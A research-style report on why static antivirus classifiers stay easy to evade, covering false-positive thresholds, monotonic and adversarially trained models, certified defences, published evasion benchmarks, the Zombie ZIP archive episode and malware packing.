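### What a higher threshold gives away

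Raising a classifier's threshold to avoid false alarms helps an attacker even if the classifier gives no credit for harmless content. If the vendor in the made-up example raises the threshold from 2 to 3.5, malware that scored between those values passes without any change. The attacker also needs only three pieces of text, instead of six, to bring a score of 5 down to the threshold.

Two of the attack studies measured this on research models by setting the detection threshold for a false-positive rate of 1% and then 0.1%. Ling and colleagues tested MalConv and two models that read maps of a program's structure, MalGraph and Magic. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% reduced the share of unaltered malware detected from 99% to 93% for MalGraph, to 89% for Magic and to 87% for MalConv.

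They then ran their own attack, MalGuise, and several others at both settings. MMO rewrites a program's bytes with full access to the model. SRL inserts instructions that do nothing, but only into the model's map of the program, so it doesn't produce a working file. UPX is an ordinary packer that doesn't adapt to the detector. The table shows evasion rates for some of the combinations.

| Attack | Model | At 1% FPR | At 0.1% FPR |
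|---|---|---|---|
| UPX | Magic | 3% | 40% |
| MMO | MalGraph | 16% | 52% |
| SRL | Magic | 25% | 87% |
| MalGuise | MalConv | 34% | 97% |
| MalGuise | MalGraph | 97% | 98% |

The detection threshold matters most for weaker attacks. MalGuise already got nearly everything past MalGraph at an FPR of 1%, so lowering the FPR could add almost nothing. Against MalConv, its evasion rate nearly tripled at the lower FPR. However, when Ling and colleagues limited the attack to the kinds of instructions that had worked best, it reached 98% even at an FPR of 1%. A lower threshold can therefore stop an unskilled attacker or a plain packer but do little against a well-tuned attack.

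A lower false-positive rate (FPR) lets more unaltered malware through and makes altered malware harder to detect, and these effects combine. At an FPR of 1%, MalGraph detected 99.3% of the malware, and MMO then got 15.6% of the detected files past it, so it would still catch about 84% of all the samples after the attack. At 0.1%, it detected 92.8%, and MMO got 52.3% of those past it, which leaves about 44%. The tenfold reduction in FPR therefore lowered detection by about 7 percentage points before the attack and about 40 points after it. A vendor that chose its threshold using only unaltered malware would badly underestimate how much detection it would lose at the lower setting.

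*PhantomCall* reports newer results of the same kind. Its best attack on a model that uses only the function call graph succeeded 85% of the time at an FPR of 1% and 97% of the time at 0.1%. On MalGraph, the success rate was about 97% at both FPRs.

Lowering the FPR can make evasion about five times faster, even when evasion rates are near 100% at both settings. In *PhantomCall*, the fastest version of the attack on MalConv produced 245 successful files per hour at an FPR of 1% and 1,234 at 0.1%. Against the function-call model, the same change raised the rate from 9 to 42 per hour.

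Raising the detection threshold to avoid false alarms can let through a lot of malware that nobody has altered. The study's researchers collected malware from 2025 and kept only the samples that each model detected at each threshold. MalConv detected 3,662 samples at a false-positive rate of 1% but only 559 at 0.1%, which requires a higher threshold, so it lost about 85% of its detections. MalGraph went from 3,234 to 2,605, a loss of about 19%. Both models were trained on older files and probably scored the new malware less confidently, and a higher threshold removes the least confident detections first. In the test by Ling and colleagues, where the training and test files came from the same collection, MalConv's detection rate fell by only about 13 percentage points.

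When a vendor sets a stricter limit on false alarms, a model that is out of date with current malware loses much more of its detection rate than a recently trained one. An attacker with new malware may not need an adversarial attack to evade the outdated model.

It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial products. Vendors may work at much lower false-positive rates than 0.1%, as Kaspersky did with the network it described, which would probably make the effect larger for a single model. But they also retrain their models and combine them with signatures, which have no threshold to raise. A direct test would scan the same altered files with one product at its default setting and again at its most aggressive one. If the evasion rate fell sharply at the aggressive setting, the default threshold would explain much of the gap, but if it barely changed, the cause would lie in the features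 the product uses.

### Rules that would flag too much

A vendor can also let malware through by deciding not to use a rule. For example, *PhantomCall* presents rules that look for the structural traces its attack leaves in a program. The rules caught every altered file but also flagged between 9.5% and 17.4% of harmless files.

No vendor could let such a rule flag files as malware on its own. On 999,000 harmless files, the most precise of the rules would raise about 95,000 false alarms, a rate 190 times the limit that Virus Bulletin sets for a whole static scanner. A vendor could still use the rule as one input to a classifier, but the rule would then carry less weight and catch less malware. Making the rule more precise would also be difficult, because a simple change to the attack made the most precise rule less effective.

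This is a sound example of false alarms keeping a detection rule out of use, although the researchers wrote the rules quickly, and a vendor with many more harmless files to test on might write better ones. Such examples are much harder to find in commercial products because vendors don't publish the rules they reject. Outsiders tend to see that a scanner missed a file and assume the vendor was avoiding false alarms.

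The "Zombie ZIP" episode of March 2026 shows how easily malware can get past scanners. A ZIP file bundles and compresses other files, and its header records how the contents are stored. The researcher Christopher Aziz showed that when the header falsely describes compressed contents as uncompressed, most scanners don't decompress them. They scan the compressed data, which looks like random bytes, and find nothing that matches a signature. According to SC Media, only one of the 51 VirusTotal engines Aziz tried detected such a file.

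Bruno Ferreira reported in Tom's Hardware's *Zombie ZIP vulnerability lets compressed malware leisurely stroll past 95% of antivirus* (2026) that 60 of 63 products still missed the file six days after Aziz's method became public. Ordinary programs such as 7-Zip cannot open the file, so an attacker also needs a small loader program to extract the malware. Ferreira suggested that vendors don't target the loaders because the number of false positives would "almost certainly be enormous", since many games and other programs load compressed data.

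That is plausible, but the journalist inferred it, and no vendor's statement supports it. It also explains only why products don't flag the loaders. The scanners missed the malware because they relied on the header, and a product could compare the header with the actual contents without flagging any loader. This check might raise some false alarms on damaged downloads, but most people already can't use an archive that ordinary programs can't open, so a warning would probably do little harm.

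CERT/CC published the method as a vulnerability on 9 March and withdrew that judgment on 24 March. In its *Retraction of "Antivirus and Endpoint Detection and Response Archive Scanning Engines"* (2026), it explained that it had wrongly believed standard Windows and Linux tools could extract the contents. Because an attacker needs a special loader, CERT/CC reclassified the method as a way to disguise malware without breaking a security boundary. The count of 60 out of 63 is therefore less alarming than it looked in the first reports, because the ZIP file can do nothing until a loader unpacks it, and a scanner may then get another chance to examine the malware in its normal form.

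The retraction does not mention false alarms as a reason for the misses, and the CERT Coordination Center still advises vendors to consider warning customers about such headers. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, confirmed to the center that ClamAV cannot scan these files. Cisco called this a "hardening suggestion" to consider for future releases, which sounds more like a low priority than a fear of flagging harmless archives.

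## Would a more robust classifier raise too many false alarms?

Song and colleagues' first hypothesis is that vendors tolerate fragile scanners to avoid false alarms. If so, a scanner that resisted altered malware should flag more harmless files or miss more ordinary malware. Researchers have tested this by building such classifiers, almost entirely with open models, and their results range from no measurable loss to a 40-percentage-point drop in detection.

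### The vendor's problem in two versions

Let f(x) be the score that a classifier gives to file x, and t the threshold. A vendor that considers only malware as it finds it wants the f and t that

maximise P(f(x) ≥ t, given that x is malicious)
subject to P(f(x) ≥ t, given that x is harmless) ≤ α

The first probability is the TPR and the second is the FPR. The limit α is small: Virus Bulletin, for example, allows 0.05%.

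Now let V(x) be the set of all files that an attacker could make from x and that still do what x does, including x itself. A vendor that expects the worst version of every sample wants to

maximise P(the lowest score in V(x) ≥ t, given that x is malicious)
subject to the same limit α

This second quantity is the robust TPR. It can never exceed the ordinary TPR, because x is one of the files in V(x).

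The best classifier for unaltered malware may be a poor one for malware that an attacker has altered to evade detection. Familiar text from well-known software helps to separate harmless files from unaltered malware, so the first classifier uses it. An attacker can easily add such text, so a classifier designed for altered malware ignores it and has less information to work with. This classifier loses little detection if the features that an attacker can't change still separate malware from harmless programs. If they don't, some harmless programs will look just like altered malware, and the vendor has to flag both or neither.

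### Classifiers that ignore signs of harmlessness

One approach to the second problem is a classifier whose score can't fall when someone adds material to a file. Such a classifier is monotonic, meaning that if every feature of file x′ is at least as large as the same feature of file x, then the scores satisfy f(x) ≤ f(x′). The simplest way to get this property is to forbid negative weights. The classifier then counts only evidence of malice, and it labels a file harmless when the total is too low.

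The made-up classifier from the discussion of the Cylance attack can illustrate the trade-off. It gave +2 for packed code, +3 for functions that tamper with other programs and −0.5 for each piece of familiar text, and it flagged any file that scored above 2. In this example, it also gives +4 for code that switches off security software, and it scans 100,000 harmless files and 1,000 malicious ones. The monotonic version drops the −0.5 and keeps the rest.

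| Files | Number | Ordinary score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless programs with no suspicious features | 99,050 | 0 or less | 0 |
| Games: packed, tampering functions, eight pieces of familiar text | 900 | 1 | 5 |
| Small harmless tools: packed, tampering functions, no familiar text | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Malware: packed, tampering functions | 700 | 5 | 5 |
| Malware that also switches off security software | 300 | 9 | 9 |

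The two versions then perform as follows:

| | Ordinary, threshold 2 | Monotonic, threshold 2 | Monotonic, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.05% | 0.95% | 0% |
| TPR on unaltered malware | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| TPR after attackers add familiar text | 0% | 100% | 30% |

The familiar text was the only thing that distinguished the games from the malware, and the monotonic model can't use it. At the old threshold, it raises 950 false alarms where the ordinary model raised 50. To get the false-positive rate back below 0.05%, the vendor has to raise the threshold to 5 and miss 700 pieces of malware. Switching to the monotonic model lowers detection by 70 percentage points for a vendor that insists on a 0.05% limit, but not at all for one that accepts 1%.

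The vendor can recover some of this with evidence that an attacker can't fake. If an allowlist of exact hashes covered 850 of the 900 games, the monotonic model at threshold 2 would flag 100 harmless files, an FPR of 0.1%. The remaining 50 games would be the new or rare ones, which Li and colleagues found are the ones a vendor knows least about.

### What monotonic models cost in experiments

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested this idea on program files in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They retrained two models without negative weights, MalConv and one based on informative six-byte sequences. They let an attacker with full knowledge of each model add an unused section of any size to the malware. This got 95.4% of the test malware past the ordinary MalConv and 0.6% past the non-negative one. Every attack on the ordinary sequence model succeeded once the attacker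 had added the 41 most harmless-looking sequences, while no attack on its non-negative version succeeded.

The other main experiment of that year used decision trees. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) checked whether an attacker could easily change each feature of an earlier detector, and in which direction. For example, an attacker can easily add an imported function that the program never uses, but it is hard to remove one that the program needs. The researchers kept about 100,000 of 200,000 features and dropped those that an attacker could easily change in either direction, such as header metadata. Some of the features they kept come from running the file in a sandbox, so this was not a purely static scanner.

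They found a clever way to use digital signatures. A trusted publisher's signature is evidence that a file is harmless, which a monotonic model can't normally use. They therefore defined a feature that equals 1 when the trusted publisher has *not* signed the file. Removing a signature then raises the score, and lowering the score would require a signature that the attacker presumably can't get. But attackers can sign files with stolen certificates, so the guarantee depends on the security of the certificate system.

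| Model | FPR | TPR, ordinary | TPR, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv (Fleshman and colleagues) | about 9% | 97.2% | 88.8% |
| Six-byte sequences (Fleshman and colleagues) | about 8% | 98.7% | 88.5% |
| Decision trees (Incer and colleagues) | about 1% | 74.6% | 61.9% |

The FPRs in the first two rows are estimates from the models' precision, assuming that half of the test files were malicious, which the accuracy figures roughly imply. In all three cases the FPR stayed about the same and the TPR fell by 8 to 13 points. Fleshman and colleagues argue that this suits security products, whose makers would rather miss some malware than raise false alarms. Their argument is too generous to the result, because an FPR of 9% is about 180 times Virus Bulletin's limit. A vendor would have to raise the threshold a long way before using either version, which could widen the gap between them. Fleshman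 and colleagues also applied the method to spam filters, where performance fell further. On one collection of email, the share of spam caught fell from 99.3% to 82.0%, and the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8%.

These results are dated in some respects, because Incer and colleagues used files that VirusTotal had scanned between 2011 and 2014. Their data also suggest that a model's age can affect its FPR more than its robustness does. They set both models to an FPR of about 1% in March 2013. Without retraining, the ordinary model's FPR had risen to 9.6% on files from February 2014, and the monotonic model's to 9.1%.

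The protection also has limits. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers later got malware past the non-negative MalConv by adding content, and traces this to MalConv's first layer, which converts each byte into a list of numbers before the non-negative layers read it. That conversion isn't monotonic, so the model as a whole isn't either, even if every weight is positive. *Mal2GCN* therefore applies the restriction to a model that reads a map of a program's functions. Even a monotonic model protects only against additions. An attacker who packs the malware or rewrites its code can remove evidence, which may lower the score.

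### Running both kinds of model at once

A vendor can use both models. Incer and colleagues also built a combined detector that flags a file if either model does. Because the false alarms of both count towards the limit, each needs a higher threshold than it would alone. At a total FPR of about 1%, the combination caught 73% of unaltered malware, compared with about 74% for the ordinary model. The monotonic half caught 56% by itself, and no addition of the kinds they considered could hide those files. An attacker could still hide the other 17%, which only the ordinary model caught.

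This weakens the claim that robustness requires too great a sacrifice. The combination lost one or two percentage points of ordinary detection but guaranteed a minimum detection rate of 56%, compared with close to zero for the ordinary model. But the result comes from one dataset at an FPR of 1%, and the example above shows that a monotonic model can do well at 1% and badly at 0.05%.

Microsoft did much the same in a commercial product, adding its first monotonic models to Defender's cloud service in late 2018 and citing the work by Incer and colleagues. By the time of the Cylance attack it had three. They run beside the ordinary models because, as Microsoft expected, they detect less malware overall. Microsoft says one of them protects about 200,000 devices a month from malware that nothing else catches. It also says that these models are key to stopping attacks like the one on Cylance,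 and that they ignore digital signatures, so signing malware with a stolen certificate doesn't help it evade them.

A large vendor therefore found the false alarms tolerable, at least from models that contribute to a verdict alongside others. Microsoft's account gives no false-positive rate, however. Microsoft also uses a further model to combine the outputs of all its classifiers, so unless the monotonic model can block a file by itself, adding harmless content can still lower the combined score through the other models. Monotonic models also protect less against attacks that rearrange a program's code, such as the one by Ling and colleagues. Microsoft Defender resisted that attack worst of the five products they tested.

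### Adversarial training

Adversarial training shows the classifier altered malware while it learns. Lucas, Pai and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, write the aim as

minimise over θ the sum, over all training files x, of
λ × (highest loss over the variants of x) + (1 − λ) × (loss on x)

θ is the model's parameters, and the loss measures how wrong the model is about a file. The first term is the loss on the worst variant, and the second is the loss on the unaltered file. The weight λ, often 0.5, sets how much each counts. Nobody can search all the variants, so the trainer runs an attack against the current model and trains on the worst variant it finds.

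Nothing in this formula limits false alarms. The vendor limits them afterwards by setting a threshold, and the training may have made that harder. When a model learns to call malware with a lot of added harmless content malicious, it also becomes more likely to flag harmless programs that contain such content. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, a 2018 paper, found that its adversarially trained models tended to miss less malware but have higher false-positive rates. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that earlier attempts at robustness had raised the false-positive rate to as much as 85% for PDF malware and 67% for Android malware. Its own method kept the rate low by requiring the verdict to hold only for variants within a small distance of the original.

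Lucas and colleagues trained on program bytes, which is expensive because each altered file takes between 30 seconds and a few hours to make. They used more than 140 parallel processes on 13 servers, and one pass through the training data still took one to ten days. The training helped a great deal against the attack it had used:

| Attack | Success before training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
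| Moving blocks of code elsewhere in the file | 90% | 5% |
| Replacing instructions with equivalent ones | 26% | 6% |
| Adding bytes where the program never runs them | 84% | 30% |

It also reduced the success of unseen attacks by up to 65%. The same researchers, Lucas, Lin and colleagues, have since worked on shortening the training. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* starts from a quicker method that trains without real adversarial files.

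Lucas and colleagues also measured a less compute-intensive defence, which masks a random 25% of a program's code bytes before the classifier reads the file. It cut the success rate of the block-moving attack from 86% to 65%, but at an FPR of 0.1% the TPR fell from 96% to 56%. If those success rates held for all detected malware, the undefended model would catch about 13% of the malware after the attack, and the masked model about 20%. The defence would then lose 40 points of detection on unaltered malware and gain about 6 points on altered malware. If every defence were like this, the false-positive trade-off would explain nearly all of why static scanners stay easy to evade.

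Other experiments showed little or no trade-off. In *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024), a study of a model that classifies programs from reports of their behaviour, hardening slightly raised accuracy on unaltered files. The paper notes that the hardened model had trained for longer, so the gain may be unrelated to robustness.

Training on altered files also gives outsiders a new way to cause false alarms. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) used the usual attack tools in reverse, altering harmless programs until a detector flagged them. This worked about as well as hiding malware. Adding such files to the training data degraded the detector more than adding altered malware did. A monotonic model would be especially vulnerable to the first attack, because harmless-looking content cannot offset even one suspicious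 addition. Few people have a motive to get harmless software blocked, though a competitor or a prankster might, and people have deliberately caused false alarms through VirusTotal.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below some size can alter the verdict. One type cuts the file into chunks, classifies each one separately, and takes a majority vote. If 10 of 12 chunks are classified as malicious and the attacker can affect only three, the worst result is 7 to 5 and the verdict stands. If the attacker can affect four, the vote may be tied and the proof no longer holds. Another type repeatedly deletes or blanks out random bytes, classifies each altered copy, and takes a majority vote. *Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) extends this second method from bytes to groups of PE features, blanking some out and adding noise to others.

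Limiting the size of an attacker's changes is a weak point because malware authors have no reason to keep their changes small, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) argue in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. They start instead from the kinds of change an attacker can make and ask which features those changes can't reduce. They picked 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections or imported functions, that an attacker without the source code can raise but not easily lower. A monotonic model on those features is robust however many changes the attacker makes.

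They also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic detector working on suitably transformed features. To see why, take the robust detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 0 for harmless and 1 for malicious. A detector that outputs this feature is monotonic, and by assumption the attacker's changes can't lower the feature from 1 to 0. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find useful features, but it shows that forbidding the score to fall loses no detection if the features are right. The detection that monotonic models lose in practice therefore comes from features that are too fragile or too few.

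The researchers used eight automatic attacks to try to get 200 malware samples past each model. They measured ordinary performance by the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Model | AUC | Malware that survived all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, EMBER features | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| The same, monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Monotonic, 40 hand-picked features | 76.2% | 100% |
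| Random forest, EMBER features | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| Random forest, without the fragile EMBER features | 95.2% | 100% |
| Boosted decision trees, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |

Making a model monotonic on EMBER's features reduced its accuracy without making it more robust, because many of those features are proportions, which an attacker can lower by adding other material. Removing the fragile features lowered the AUC of the random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, by only one point, and no attack then succeeded against it. Adversarial training did not reduce performance.

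That is weak evidence against the trade-off hypothesis, because the AUC averages performance over every FPR from 0% to 100%, while vendors care about rates below 0.1%. That range contributes at most a tenth of a percentage point to the AUC, so a defence could halve the detection rate at a vendor's threshold without visibly changing it. The test set held only 4,611 harmless files, of which Virus Bulletin's limit would allow about two false alarms, so even a direct measurement at that threshold would have depended mostly on luck. The random forest's 100% also rests on 200 samples and attacks that stopped after 60 seconds.

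### Thirty models on the same files

The studies so far used different files and thresholds, so their false-positive trade-offs can't be compared. For *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 open detectors on the same 600,000 or so files and attacked them with the same tools. They set most of the detectors to a false-positive rate of 1%. The certified detectors decide by majority vote and have no adjustable threshold, so their false-positive rates varied.

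Ordinary performance is measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are real. The robustness score averages the detection rate over the size of the change, using attacks that modified 5,000 unpacked malware samples by adding between a few bytes and several megabytes. Both scores run from 0 to 1. BBDnn is a neural network that reads only roughly the first 100 KB of a file.

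| Model | F1 on unaltered files | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| EMBER decision trees | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| BBDnn, certified by random deletion | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, certified by chunks | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| MalConv, certified by random deletion | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| MalConv, certified by chunks | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| ResNet18, which reads the file as an image | 0.97 | 0.01 |

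The EMBER model was the best both on unaltered files and under attack, whereas a strict trade-off would make the best models on unaltered files the worst under attack. Among the six models with the highest F1 scores, robustness ranged from 0.01 to 0.80, so a vendor that accepted an FPR of 1% could have chosen a far more robust model without losing ordinary detection performance.

Certification often made things worse. Ponte and colleagues suggest that the attack added pieces of harmless programs that filled whole chunks, and these chunks then counted as votes for harmless. The true figures for certified models may be lower still, because the researchers tested them only on files made to fool other models. Attacking the certified models directly took too much computing power.

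The EMBER model's 0.80 calls for some caution, because the attack tools discussed earlier got most samples past versions of EMBER, partly by making kinds of change that this benchmark leaves out. BBDnn probably owes its score to reading only a short part of the file, since most added content falls outside that part. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that attacks aimed at this limit might do better. The ranking therefore applies to only three families of attack. Even so, the differences between models are much larger than any loss in ordinary performance.

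### Weaknesses that false alarms don't explain

The trade-off doesn't obviously explain some of the weaknesses that Song and colleagues found in commercial scanners, such as sensitivity to an added section or to one byte of a section name. It is hard to see which harmless programs a vendor protects by treating a file with six sections differently from the same file with five. Section count is also one of the features that Gimenez and colleagues chose because attackers can raise them but not easily lower them. A vendor could require that a higher section count never lowers the malware score and leave the rest of the model unchanged, which would probably add few false alarms.

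Vendors can defend rules that match section names. A rule that looks for an odd name used by one malware family almost never flags a harmless file, so it is worth having even though anyone can rename a section. Removing it would lose detections without making the product any harder to evade. On this view, the problem is the lack of a more general rule to catch malware that evades the specific one. The false-positive trade-off could still explain that lack, because a more general rule would flag more harmless files.

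The academic results don't settle the matter, because most use an FPR of 1% or 0.1%, and the trade-off could well be worse at the lower rates that products may need. At a very low limit, the threshold depends on the few harmless programs that look most like malware, such as the games in the example, and these are the hardest for a robust model to clear. Huynh et al. (2026), in *Toward Robust Malware Detection*, note that collections as large as EMBER2024, which has 3.2 million samples and a separate set of evasive malware, allow tests at very low FPRs.

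### When the price is worth paying

A vendor may also reject a robust model because too few attackers alter their malware to justify the cost. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this into a simple formula. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack beats the ordinary model, that none gains anything against the robust one, and that all errors cost the same. The robust model then breaks even when

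z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

In antivirus scanning, p is tiny. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and a tenth of the malicious files are altered, p is 0.01%, so the robust model can make about one extra error per 10,000 files and still be worth using. Since nearly all files are harmless, this allows the FPR to rise by roughly 0.01 percentage points. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the allowance rises to about 0.1 points. On these assumptions, a vendor would be sensible to reject a defence that raised the FPR by one percentage point.

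If the vendor instead holds the FPR fixed, the more robust model misses more unaltered malware. In the figures from Incer and colleagues, the ordinary model catches 74.6% of unaltered malware and, at worst, none of the altered malware, while the monotonic model catches 61.9% of both. The monotonic model therefore catches more overall than the ordinary model once at least 17% of malware is altered. The combined detector does so once only about 3% is altered. These thresholds assume that attackers alter malware only in ways that the monotonic model resists, which favours the defence.

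### The test that would settle it

If the hypothesis is right, products with fewer false alarms should be easier to evade. To test this, researchers would alter the same malware to evade each product, using that product's verdicts as feedback, and check that the altered files still work. On the same day and with the same settings, they would also have each product scan a large set of harmless files, including rare ones. EXE-Bench comes close to this design, but it tests open models at one fixed false-positive rate.

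Two tests run for other purposes allow a rough comparison. In March 2026, AV-Comparatives counted the false alarms of consumer products, and in April *PhantomCall* scanned its altered files with products from some of the same brands.

| Product | False alarms | Altered files missed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Defender | 3 | 18.3% |
| Bitdefender | 4 | 14.3% |
| Norton | 9 | 17.1% |

No pattern is visible, but three products are probably too few to show one. The misses may also include malware that the products never recognised. Kaspersky had the fewest false alarms in that March test and the lowest evasion rate of the five products that Ling and colleagues attacked in 2024. The tests were about two years apart, but these results suggest that a vendor can do well on both measures.

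A vendor with better data and more analysts will probably raise fewer false alarms and also be harder to evade, so comparing more products would still hide a real trade-off within each one. Changing the sensitivity of a single product avoids this problem, but it tests only the threshold. To test the features as well, a vendor would have to retrain its model without the fragile ones and compare false alarms on its customers' files, and only the vendor has both the model and the files.

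## Do real attackers use the methods that researchers test?

Song and colleagues also suggest that vendors concentrate on the malware now in circulation, which gets past scanners by methods other than the ones researchers test. This explains the gap only if criminals do prefer those other methods and if defending against them does little to fix the weaknesses that researchers find. The evidence about criminals is fairly good, but the evidence about vendors is thin.

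### How criminals usually get past a scanner

Most malware is packed, meaning that the original program is compressed or encrypted and stored with a short unpacking routine. When the user opens the file, the routine restores the program in memory and starts it. A scanner that reads only the file cannot match a signature for the malware's own code, because that code is unreadable until it is unpacked. The simplest packers restore the whole program at once, while the most elaborate restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) used files that a security vendor had analysed for customers around the world between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files were packed, and so were up to half of the harmless ones.

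Vendors can obtain and study well-known packers, but malware authors often write their own. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* links one ransomware group, Hive0163, to several private crypters. Lindsay Kaye, who analyzes malware at HUMAN Security, says in Help Net Security's *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (2026) that toolkits and home-made techniques for disguising code can make analysis "very challenging".

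Packing also lets attackers easily produce a new variant for each victim, because packing the same malware with a new key changes the file's hash. When Aghakhani and colleagues wrote their paper, VirusTotal was receiving over 680,000 new samples a day on average, some of which were only repacked copies of older ones. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found seven distinct builds of one ransomware program made within six days, and suspects that a language model helped.

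Studies of signing abuse showed that criminals also sign malware with stolen or fraudulently obtained certificates. The sample Unit 42 found most often in a collection of AI-linked malware was a fake recipe application with a signed installer, and the issuing authority has since revoked the certificate. Other attackers use legitimate tools. Hive0163 used a script for PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, to keep access to a victim's server for more than a week. A script isn't a PE file, so the method of adding sections to programs doesn't apply to it.

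These habits fit the claim that criminals have little need for the methods in research papers, but they fit less well with the weaknesses that Song and colleagues found. A criminal who repacks malware for each victim changes its file hash every time, so even a vendor that looks only at current malware has good reason not to rely on file hashes. Adding one byte also changes the hash, with a much smaller edit than the repacking criminals routinely do.

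The hypothesis is better at explaining why a vendor might leave such a weakness unfixed. If a criminal can repack a program in seconds, a scanner that detects malware despite an extra byte but misses the repacked copy protects hardly anyone. The vendor would gain more by recognising the crypter, or by catching the malware after it unpacks itself.

Outsiders can't see how vendors divide their effort. Laboratory tests give vendors little reason to prepare for malware that nobody has released yet. Microsoft, however, was already using monotonic models before the Cylance attack, so at least one large vendor was preparing for an attack that researchers had described but criminals were not known to use.

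### What a classifier learns from packed files

To test how well machine learning copes with packing, Aghakhani and colleagues began with 50,724 Windows programs seen in 2017. Every malicious program in the set was packed. They ran all the programs through nine well-known packers and one they wrote themselves. This gave them about 341,000 files for which they knew both the packer and whether the program inside was malicious. When they compared the behaviour of the packed files with that of the originals, about 95% matched.

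Researchers trained a random forest on static features such as headers, imported functions and short byte sequences. When the training set contained packed malware but only unpacked harmless files, the classifier partly learned to detect packing, and it wrongly flagged 23.4% of new packed harmless files, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on harmless files from four of the packers and malicious files from the other five. They then tested it with the packers swapped, so that the harmless files came from the five and the malicious ones from the four. The classifier was right between 0.01% and 12.57% of the time, depending on how they divided the packers, whereas guessing would be right half the time. It did this badly because it judged each file almost entirely by its packer.

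The classifier could still distinguish most harmless packed files from malicious ones, however. When the training set contained harmless and malicious files from the same nine packers, and no unpacked files, it wrongly flagged about 12% of harmless files and missed about 11% of malicious ones. Packers leave some traces of the original program. UPX, for example, keeps one imported function from each library the program uses, and most packers keep the headers of CAB archives (a Windows format for bundling files) stored inside a program. In this collection, programs with such archives were much more often harmless than malicious, so the classifier treated the headers as a sign of harmlessness. That helps on average, but the headers don't show what the program does.

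The traces also differ between packers. To simulate a new packer, Aghakhani and colleagues left each packer out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on files from that packer.

| Packer left out of training | Harmless files wrongly flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| kkrunchy | 83% | 3% |
| PECompact | 47% | 2% |
| tElock | 44% | 2% |
| Obsidium | 17% | 3% |
| UPX | 11% | 4% |
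| PELock | 7% | 4% |
| Themida | 6% | 3% |
| MPRESS | 5% | 5% |
| Petite | 5% | 4% |

The errors in this table are mostly false alarms, which hurt honest software companies that choose an unusual packer. Criminals with their own packers evaded detection more often. When the researchers trained the classifier on files from well-known packers and tested it on real-world packed files, it missed about 42% of the malware and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless files.

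The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire original program. The classifier still got about 73% of the packed files right, but only by using file size and randomness, since the harmless programs happened to be larger. Without these two features, and with byte sequences chosen from a balanced set, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. A vendor that examines only the file has to flag every program from such a packer or let them all through.

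### False alarms on packed files

In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues sent 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each packer to VirusTotal and looked at six engines that used machine learning on static features only. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged 67% to 92% of the harmless files and 66% to 91% of the malicious ones. For any one engine and packer, the two rates always differed by less than two percentage points. For example, one engine flagged 91.1% of the harmless files packed with PELock and 91.2% of the malicious ones, so its verdict on such a file gave almost no information about whether the file was malicious.

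The test files were unusual, which may help explain why these rates are over a thousand times Virus Bulletin's limit even though vendors are said to do almost anything to avoid false alarms. The researchers had packed the files in the laboratory, so their hashes were on no allowlist and any signature from the original publisher no longer matched. Commercial software that uses the same packers usually reaches customers with a valid signature and in many identical copies. The vendors may also run their engines more aggressively on VirusTotal than in their products. The result is therefore better evidence that vendors tolerate false alarms on rare files than that their customers see thousands of them.

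It also complicates the present-threat hypothesis. Treating packing as suspicious is a sensible response to malware that is mostly packed, and it catches a lot. But it gives the scanner little information about the malware itself, and a criminal can evade detection by finding a packer that the scanner doesn't recognise as a packer.

More recent work mostly supports the original finding. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) trained a neural network on six mixtures of files from the same 2017 collection, ranging from one in which no harmless file was packed to one in which all were. They used a tool called TRUSTEE to build a small decision tree that imitated the network, then inspected the tree's most important features. They judged that 85–90% of these came from packing, file metadata or stray pieces of text rather than malicious behaviour. The tree only approximates the network,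 and the percentage depends partly on their judgement because they sorted the features by hand. Few static features describe behaviour directly in any case.

Newer results conflict on how well classifiers handle packers that were not in their training data. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on images of files from a varied set of packers generalise well to unseen ones. This doesn't flatly contradict the 2020 results, since that classifier also did fairly well on six of the nine packers it had not seen. A classifier may do well on average even if a few packers cause most of its errors, and an attacker can choose which packer to use.

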